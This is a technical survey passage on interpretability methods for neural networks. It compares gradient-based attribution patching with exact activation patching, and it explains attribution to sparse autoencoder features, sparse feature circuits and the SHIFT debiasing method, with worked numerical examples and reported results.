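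When they ranked neurons using only images of lemons and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the convolutional layer, the network became very accurate on lemons, while its accuracy on the typical class was lower than after random removal. This shows that the ranking is specific to the class. But accuracy on lemon images would also rise if the network predicted "lemon" more often regardless of the image.

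To test the patch score, they used a photograph of two traffic lights and ranked a convolutional layer's neurons by their contribution to the attributions around the light on the right. Removing the top 1% moved the positive attributions to the light on the left, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead removed the top 1% by total conductance, the attributions scattered and confidence fell to 0.939. The patch score therefore identified neurons that mattered specifically for the light on the right, and the network could still recognise a traffic light from the one on the left.

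## Measuring gradient estimates against activation patching

Activation patching measures a unit's effect exactly, so researchers have used it to check gradient estimates for attention heads, neurons, whole layers and the connections between them.

### A first-order estimate

Let a be a unit's activation on the prompt under study and a′ its activation on a second prompt. Write M(a) for the output as a function of that one activation, with the later layers recomputed whenever it changes. The effect of patching is

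Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion around a gives

Δ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed keeping only the first term. This is input times gradient with the second prompt as the baseline, but with the sign reversed, because it predicts what happens when the unit moves to its baseline value.

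One forward pass on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes for any number of units. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as the estimates. Nanda admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones. But the number of activations to patch grows quickly with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

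The estimate depends on which prompt supplies the gradient. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), patching x between 0 and 2 changes the output by 1 in either direction, but the estimated size of the change is 0 using the gradient at x = 2 and 2 using the gradient at x = 0. Nanda suggests using the estimates to choose which units to patch exactly, as do Kramár and colleagues. Underestimates are then the more serious problem, because exact patching corrects the inflated scores of chosen units but never checks a unit whose score was too low for it to be chosen.

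### Large and small changes

Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 small with the indirect object identification task. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should predict "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The estimates were close to the exact effects for the outputs of attention heads, the queries, keys and values that heads compute with, and the outputs of most whole layers. They were poor for the entire residual stream and the first MLP.

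A linear approximation should work best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. The first MLP is a special case. Nanda thinks it largely extends the token embeddings in this model. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly between two of them.

He also blames layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the stream before each layer. Rescaling cancels any change in the stream's length, so the gradient is zero along the stream's current direction. If the old and new streams are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient estimate includes the effect of adding the new direction but not the effect of removing the old one.

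This explanation is incomplete at best. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work without LayerNorm, repeated the comparison on the residual stream, and found that attribution patching was about as inaccurate as in the original model. Attention and the MLPs are still nonlinear without LayerNorm, so they may account for most of the error.

A gradient estimate can be wrong about the effect of patching and still be informative. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over when an earlier head stops working. Patching the earlier head can therefore have almost no effect on the output, even though the output changes at activations partway between the original and the patched one. The gradient may reflect that intermediate change, giving a large estimate that indicates the head is important.

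### Estimating connections

A circuit is a small set of internal units and connections that accounts for a behaviour, so finding one means scoring connections as well as units. In a transformer, a component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching the connection, or edge, from u to v as

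(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two prompts. One backward pass gives the gradient for every receiving component, and therefore the scores for all 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues count in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time after patching them exactly. They used three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used a different output measure.

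But EAP's scores were inaccurate estimates of patching effects. When a small model was tested on completing documentation for Python functions, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. Inaccurate scores can still recover a known circuit, because this only requires ranking the right edges near the top. Running ACDC on the edges EAP selected improved the results further. Syed and colleagues also caution that the handmade circuits are imperfect.

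### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important units that attribution patching misses, and identified two common causes.

An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for the available tokens into weights. If only one token's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that token's advantage over the rest. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If patching the key lowers s to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but a gradient estimate from the slope at s = 6 gives a fall of only 0.03.

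The remedy is to calculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimate = (patched weights − original weights) · ∂M/∂(weights)

In the example, this recovers the full change of 0.995. The calculation for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A unit can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

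To prevent this, a procedure called GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream. It then adds the absolute values of these estimates and divides by L − 1. If the indirect effect in the example passes through a single layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.10/11 = 0.10. This matches the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here, but it shows how one uncancelled estimate keeps the unit's score from falling close to zero. GradDrop needs up to L extra backward passes.

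Kramár and colleagues call the method with both fixes AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes needed to find the units with the largest effects and confirm them by patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of units, and AtP\* improved on it further. When they scored attention units on a prompt about the country a city is in, most of the improvement came from the attention fix. AtP\* still missed a small minority of units.

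The evidence for cancellation is thinner. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. In two, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect, so something else must explain it. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. They recommend the attention fix for attention units and the plain estimate for neurons when averaging. All these tests concern ranking, so they don't show how closely the estimates match the effect sizes.

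The ranking may still miss some important units, so another proposed check patches random subsets of the low-ranked units. If the output changes little whether or not a unit is in the subset, this puts a statistical upper limit on that unit's effect.

### Adding integration steps

Hanna and colleagues addressed saturation differently, with a method called EAP-IG. It scores edges with IG-inputs, which averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts. Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much computation as EAP.

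Averaging gradients over blended inputs also allows a more general output metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is zero when nothing has been patched, and since it can't be negative, its gradient there is zero too. A single gradient taken on the unpatched model therefore gives every edge a score of zero, while the blended inputs give useful gradients.

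Hanna and colleagues judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the second prompt. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small and also built circuits from exact patching scores for comparison.

| Task | Example | EAP and EAP-IG | Circuits from exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | Both level off at about 0.6 | Quickly exceed 0.8 |
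| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | Both exceed 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or more) | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher | No clear advantage |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | EAP completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges | Avoid EAP's failure |
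| Category | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | With 2,000 edges, EAP reaches about half and EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful | Less faithful than EAP-IG with KL divergence |

With the task's own measure, EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout. EAP failed on subject–verb agreement partly because it scored one edge too low, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Nanda's estimates were also poor for this MLP. Without that edge, much of the selected circuit received no information from the original prompt.

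EAP-IG's total error in estimating patching effects was not consistently lower than EAP's, but its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. EAP ranked the full set of edges better, though most of those edges hardly matter. EAP-IG was better at ranking the top 50 or so, where a mistake can disconnect the circuit.

These results also undermine the way Syed and colleagues evaluated EAP. Circuits from both methods shared many components with the handmade ones, yet some of EAP's circuits did not reproduce the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across pairs of tasks, but moderate overlap was a poor guide to faithfulness. For example, the circuits for categories and capitals had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components as a fraction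 of all components in either circuit). The category circuit retained 0.61 of the performance on capitals, while the capital circuit retained only 0.2 on categories. Overlap could not reveal this difference because it counts every component equally and is the same in both directions.

### Checks on newer models

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in larger models, with up to nine billion parameters. They compared estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of plain attribution patching ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

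They also tried adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass per component, and splitting this correction into five steps. The table shows some of the errors as percentages. They did not run integrated gradients on the largest models because it would have taken too much computation.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Same, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
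|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The large errors on factual recall may come partly from the choice of second prompt. Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random token for that task, but only swapped a name for the indirect object task.

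They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched unit. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so correcting for the activation function alone made the error much worse. They did not test AtP\*, which recalculates the attention weights exactly.

The gradient estimates were more accurate for the ranking of effects than for their sizes. In GPT-2, plain attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the indirect object task. The head it missed had the seventh-largest effect, but the estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th.

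The corrections themselves are harder to recommend. Zhang and Wang applied integrated gradients to each head alone, which should reproduce the exact effect with enough steps. On Pythia, the error didn't shrink, and was 18.8% at about 40 steps. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path or some of the measured error has another source. By the paper's count, even the one-step correction takes two backward passes per head, whereas patching the head takes one forward pass and needs no correction.

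Exact patches are more useful if they can also improve the estimates for other units. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this for the neurons of one MLP layer at a time:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect from one gradient.
2. Patch a small sample of neurons, drawn evenly from the high, middle and low estimates.
3. Add the sample's median error to the estimates for all neurons not yet patched.
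4. Use the rest of the budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

With 256 patches per layer, the average error on Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went only to patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it was 11% to 24% lower. The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

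Zhang and colleagues also found that the error in a head's estimated effect often recurs from prompt to prompt, so averaging over a dataset may not remove it. For factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. But on the indirect object task, the same method increased the error by 52% in one of the two models, so a correction needs checking on each new task.

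Outside language models, the estimate can fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching and activation patching correlated at only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tested, but the true effect was negative. They conclude that attribution patching's reliability depends on the model. The comparison also covered patches to layers, and Nanda expected the estimate to be inaccurate for such large changes.

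### What patching depends on

Even an exact patching result covers only what differs between the two prompts. In Nanda's example, the prompts differ only in who gives the bag. Patching between them can show how the model determines which name to predict, but not how it determines that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name.

The result also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Replacing one head's activation in the original run changes nothing, because the other still works, but copying either head's original activation into the second run restores the behaviour. If the model needs both heads, replacing either one in the original run removes the behaviour, but copying only one into the second run doesn't restore it. Patching the original run therefore tests whether a unit is necessary, and patching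 the second run tests whether it is sufficient.

The output measure can also mislead. If the logit difference is −3 on one prompt and 3 on the other, setting every logit to zero gives a difference of 0, halfway between them, without restoring any knowledge of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, systematically examine the choice of measure and second prompt, on which they note there is little consensus among researchers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give advice on the same choices and on what the results can show about a circuit.

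Patching usually tests units one at a time, so even accurate estimates of its effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In Hanna and colleagues' category task, circuits built from exact single-edge effects were less faithful than one built from EAP-IG's estimates. The EAP-IG circuit may still be misleading, because it could score well by leaving out heads that normally make the right answer less likely.

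## Attributing outputs to sparse autoencoder features

With one more step, the gradient estimates used for neurons and attention heads also work for SAE features, which are usually easier to interpret.

### From activations to SAE features

As in the background section, an SAE rewrites an activation vector h as

h = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e

where dᵢ is the direction of SAE feature i, zᵢ is its activation, c is a constant and e is the error term. Let m be the output to explain, such as a logit difference, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to h. Raising zᵢ slightly, with the rest of the sum fixed, moves h in the direction dᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of m with respect to zᵢ is therefore

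∂m/∂zᵢ = g · dᵢ

This dot product is the projection of the gradient onto the feature's direction, if the direction has length 1. The full procedure is:

1. Run the model and store h. Apply the SAE to get the feature activations, and subtract its reconstruction from h to get e.
2. Run the model backwards from m to get g.
3. Take the dot product of g with each feature's direction.
4. Multiply each result by the feature's change from its baseline value, zᵢ − z′ᵢ. This is the feature's attribution.
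5. For the error term, take the dot product of g with its change, e − e′.
6. To integrate, compute g at several points between the baseline and the actual values, and use the average in steps 3 to 5.

One backward pass and one matrix multiplication are enough to score every feature in the dictionary. The scores add up to g · (h − h′) whichever SAE we use, so the choice of SAE affects only how this total is divided.

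If gradients flow through the error term e, which is h minus the reconstruction, e cancels any change that a feature makes to the reconstruction, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat e as a constant when they compute the features' gradients. They also pass the gradient with respect to h straight back to earlier layers, so the SAE does not distort the scores there.

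### A worked example

Suppose that h has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that the output is m = x₁·x₂. Two SAE features are active:

- Feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and activation 2.
- Feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1.

The error term is (0, 0.2) and c is zero. The sum is h = (2.6, 1), so m = 2.6.

The gradient at h is (x₂, x₁) = (1, 2.6). Its dot product with feature 1's direction is 1, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives an attribution of 2. For feature 2, the dot product is 0.6 + 2.08 = 2.68 and the activation is 1, so the attribution is 2.68. The error term's attribution is 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52.

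| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 2.00 | 2.68 | 0.52 | 5.20 |
| Joint integration from zero | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.26 | 2.60 |
| Exact removal, one at a time | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.52 | 4.72 |

As with the earlier products, the scores from a single gradient add up to twice the output. Averaging the gradient while scaling both features and the error term up from zero together halves every score, so the scores add up to the output.

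Removing feature 1 or the error term changes only one coordinate, and the output is linear in each coordinate separately, so the one-gradient estimates for these two are exact. Feature 2 contributes to both coordinates. Removing it leaves (2, 0.2), with an output of 0.4, so its true effect is 2.20. The estimate of 2.68 is too high by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the product of feature 2's contributions to the two coordinates. A single gradient can therefore be inaccurate even when every other feature stays fixed, because one feature's contributions to different coordinates can interact.

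The number of steps matters too. Marks and colleagues use ten steps, which include the baseline but stop just short of the actual values. In this example, that would multiply the one-gradient scores by 0.45 instead of 0.5, so they would add up to 2.34, 10% too low.

### Zero and counterfactual baselines

Zero is a more natural baseline for an SAE feature than for a neuron or a pixel, because most features are inactive on any given token. An inactive feature has zᵢ = z′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however large its gradient is.

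But an output can also depend on the absence of a feature. Suppose that a second prompt activates feature 1 at 2, as before, does not activate feature 2, and activates a third feature, with direction (0, 1), at 1. If we use this prompt as the baseline, the one-gradient scores on the original prompt are:

- Feature 1 gets 0, because its activation is the same on both prompts.
- Feature 2 gets 2.68, as before.
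- Feature 3 gets (0 − 1) × 2.6 = −2.6.

Feature 3's negative score correctly indicates that its absence lowers the output, since adding it to the original activation would raise the output from 2.6 to 5.2. With a baseline of zero, its score would be 0 and we would not notice it.

The baseline also determines what the scores sum to. With joint integration from a second prompt, they sum to the difference in output between the prompts, provided that all the differing information passes through h. From zero, they sum to the output at h minus the output at c, because setting every feature and the error term to zero leaves c.

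### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested the zero-baseline version on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. They explained the difference between one token's logit and either a competing token's logit or the average logit of all tokens. Using either difference avoids the problem of logit shifts described earlier.

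One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento, and the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals was Albany. To answer, the model has to link the player to his team or city, then to California, and then to the state's capital. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a different order.

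Choosing the most active features would have worked much less well. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

Templeton and colleagues also asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer starts with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, so they seem to contribute specifically to the answer about the capital rather than to everything the model writes about Bryant.

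A second example was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", with "sad" and "happy" as the competing words. The top feature by either measure was for wanting to be alone, and the next was for sadness. Across this prompt and the one about the capital, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effects, compared with about 0.12 for activations.

This is good evidence that one gradient can find important features in a large model, but it comes from only two prompts. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other competing tokens, attribution and ablation sometimes highlighted general features for trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, the researchers found mostly features for the words in the input or the coming output, and no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect the relevant computation happened in layers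 they did not study.

They also tested a feature for addition in code by changing its activation. The feature had one of the ten strongest attributions when the model worked out the result of code that adds numbers. When they set its activation to five times the highest observed value, the model answered 3 instead of 2 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns a sum. This supports the feature's label, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes at normal levels, because such a large activation never occurs naturally.

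### Sparse feature circuits

Templeton and colleagues studied one layer at a time, while Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that connect features across a whole model. Most of their results are for Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, but the version they presented at a 2025 machine learning conference also covers Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia, they trained separate SAEs on the embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation it was trained on has coordinates.

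Every feature at every token position is a node in the graph, and so is every error term. Their method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts and record every node's value.
2. Use IG-activations to estimate the effect of changing each node to its value on the second prompt, or to zero.
3. Average the effects over all the pairs and keep the nodes whose average is larger than a threshold in absolute value.
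4. Estimate the effect of each connection between nodes, and keep the large ones.

If the prompts share a template, the researchers treat the same feature at different positions as different nodes. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond from one sentence to another, so the researchers first add up a feature's effects over all positions.

They compared the estimates with exact patching on 30 prompts. Estimates from a single gradient were generally accurate for both features and error terms, but they underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integration considerably improved the estimates there. Nanda had trouble with the same parts of GPT-2 small, as did Hanna and colleagues, so the weakness in early layers does not come from the choice of unit.

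The effect of a connection from an earlier node u to a later node v is

(u′ − u) · (∂v/∂u) · (∂m/∂v)

where u′ is the value of u on the second prompt. For example, if u changes by 2, v changes by 0.5 per unit of u, and m changes by 3 per unit of v, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. These slopes come from single gradients on the original prompt, so connections do not get the benefit of integration.

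Connections between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction because some of the effect may pass through an attention or MLP node in between. If 0.2 of the slope of 0.5 comes through such a node, the direct connection has a slope of 0.3 and an effect of 1.8. Without the correction, the graph would count the other 1.2 twice. *Circuit Tracing* computes connections in a linearised replacement for the model, which avoids having to estimate nonlinear relationships.

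### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues first tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Structure | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
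| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

They measured faithfulness by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value and computing

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every node has its average value. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 2/3. The researchers measured it from layer 2 onwards, counting from zero, because the earliest layers mostly handle specific words, and the words in the test sentences could be different from those used to find the circuit.

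A feature circuit needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favors features because an error term counts as one node but can contain as much information as a whole activation vector. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did only moderate damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be.

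To measure circuit completeness, Marks and colleagues ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Ablating just a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms in place. This result is more convincing than the first because the error terms cannot explain it. The ablated features were necessary, even if they weren't sufficient by themselves.

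The researchers then labelled every node in a circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Some features respond to the subject's number and others to the start of the clause. At the end of the clause, attention brings the number information forward, and further features then promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle the two structures similarly.

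A high threshold, chosen to keep the labelling manageable, left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21. The human-readable explanation therefore accounts for about a fifth of the performance, and we don't know whether the rest works the same way.

Machine learning researchers interested in AI safety also rated how interpretable the features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Random SAE features averaged 53, the most important features for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, and neurons averaged between 30 and 36. So choosing features by attribution did not favour less interpretable ones. A less specialised group of raters might have given different scores.

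Marks and colleagues also automated the process. They grouped pieces of ordinary text by what happened inside the model when it predicted the next token, then found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. The circuit for one group, which contained sequences of numbers, combined general features for moving on to the next number with specific ones for repeated patterns that contain a 3. The researchers consider evaluating such circuits an open problem, since there is no known right answer to check them against.

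### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

SHIFT, also from Marks and colleagues, uses feature attributions to change how a classifier behaves. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels could not show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The procedure is:

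1. Find the features with the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy, using a baseline of zero.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and at the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final linear layer on the same biased data.

The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features to be irrelevant. For example, they removed a feature that responded to female-associated words in biographies of women, but kept one that responded to words about nursing.

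They tested the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" in the table is how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier no longer used gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
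| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed almost all the classifier's reliance on gender, and with retraining it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT does not need balanced data, and choosing the features by human judgement worked as well as using such data to choose them. This result is a stronger test of the attributions than a readable diagram, because a method that missed the important gender features would have left the bias in place.

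However, the task was easy in some ways, because gender is a familiar concept that is easy to recognise in text, and the researchers had created the bias themselves. As Marks and colleagues say, SHIFT does not require the user to know the unwanted signal in advance, but this experiment can't show how often people would recognise one they did not expect. Adebayo and colleagues found with dog classifiers that people can be shown evidence of a shortcut and fail to act on it.

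### From features back to tokens

A feature's attribution belongs to a particular token position, but the information behind it may come from other positions. In the prompt about John, the sadness feature is active on "John feels", although the evidence for sadness is in the earlier words. We can find the source by applying attribution again, this time with the feature's activation as the output to explain.

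Suppose that a small change in input coordinate xₖ changes zᵢ at the rate ∂zᵢ/∂xₖ. By the chain rule, the input's contribution to m through feature i is approximately

(xₖ − x′ₖ) · (∂zᵢ/∂xₖ) · (g · dᵢ)

We can add this up over a token's embedding coordinates to get one number per token. In the worked example, feature 1 has an activation of 2, a slope of 1 and an attribution of 2. If one token contributes 1.5 of the activation and another contributes 0.5, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 of the attribution. Averaging the product of the two slopes along a path between inputs gives the conductance defined by Dhamdhere and colleagues, with SAE features in place of neurons. The error term also depends on the input, so the total matches the change in output only if we trace the error term's contribution back too.

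Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, use a different formula for a model that classifies people by whether they have Alzheimer's disease. They multiply each feature's importance score by ∂zᵢ/∂xₖ and sum the results, without multiplying by the input's change. The sum measures how sensitive the important features are to each token and does not divide the output among the tokens. In the example, both tokens have a slope of 1, so each would get 2, although one contributed three times as much as the other. The researchers also applied six standard methods, including integrated gradients and conductance, at both stages.

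They expected SAE features to make explanations more stable when the input changes slightly. With gradient times activation, stability hardly improved. On the binary task, the instability score (lower is better) for people with Alzheimer's was 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it. A transformer trained to combine the six methods into one stable explanation scored 5.05 without the SAE and 1.62 with it, so the benefit appeared only after training for stability. These scores do not show whether the explanations are accurate, since a wrong explanation can also be stable.

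*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) applies a similar idea to images, projecting gradients onto the SAE features of each image patch to try to make heatmaps more faithful.

Some SAEs cause a problem at this stage because their feature activations jump. For example, a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 stays at zero until its input exceeds 1, then jumps to 1. If the input rises from 0 to 1.1, the activation also rises from 0 to 1.1, but its slope is zero below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrating the slope gives only 0.1 and misses the jump. The error term jumps by the opposite amount at the same point, so the two mistakes cancel, and the total for the output can be correct even though the split between the feature and the error term is wrong.

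### Large error terms

The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The share of variance left unexplained is a poor guide to how much the error affects the output. In the worked example, the error term makes up only 0.5% of the squared length of h, yet joint integration attributes 10% of the output to it, and removing it lowers the output by 20%.

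The same thing happens in Pythia. The SAE for the residual stream after layer 3 explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.58. The SAE after layer 1 explained only 85%, but its reconstruction raised the loss by less, 0.45.

Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms generally accounted for a smaller share of the effect in better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality.

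Some of what SAEs miss is probably concepts that their dictionaries lack. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rare concepts were more likely to be missing. When the model uses a missing concept, any attribution method has to assign its contribution to the error term or to some combination of other features.

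### Feature splitting and absorption

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This feature splitting can cause a method that selects features with large scores to miss an important concept.

If a larger dictionary split feature 2 in the worked example into two features, each supplying half of its vector, each would get a one-gradient score of 1.34. Their scores would still add up to 2.68, but a threshold of 2 would exclude both. Averaging over prompts can have the same effect. If each of the eleven San Francisco features were active on a different eleventh of the prompts, each one's average score would be about an eleventh of the original. Grouping related features before applying a threshold fixes this, but someone has to decide which features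 are related.

Absorption happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE might have a feature for words that start with E that is inactive on "elephant" because the elephant feature already includes that information. With a baseline of zero, the general feature gets zero attribution on "elephant". This correctly describes how the SAE represented the word, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had not used the word's first letter.

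Average attribution scores can be an unreliable way to choose features for a circuit, as an experiment on Gemma 2B shows. The model saw examples such as "Tartan has the first letter: T" and then had to give the first letter of a word starting with E. The output was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters, and each feature's attribution score was its activation times its gradient. Over 5,000 prompts, two of the SAE's roughly 16,000 features had average scores about ten times higher than any other. A circuit built from these averages would keep only those two, even though some other feature had the highest score on about 20% of the prompts.

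These other features were less similar to the main two than randomly chosen features would be. The top feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the main two in only 6% of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The other features may be backups that become active when the main ones do not, or they may result from absorption, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one letter, one layer and one SAE, and it relies on attributions without checking them by ablation. Still, it is a good reason to look at scores for individual prompts before trusting an average circuit.

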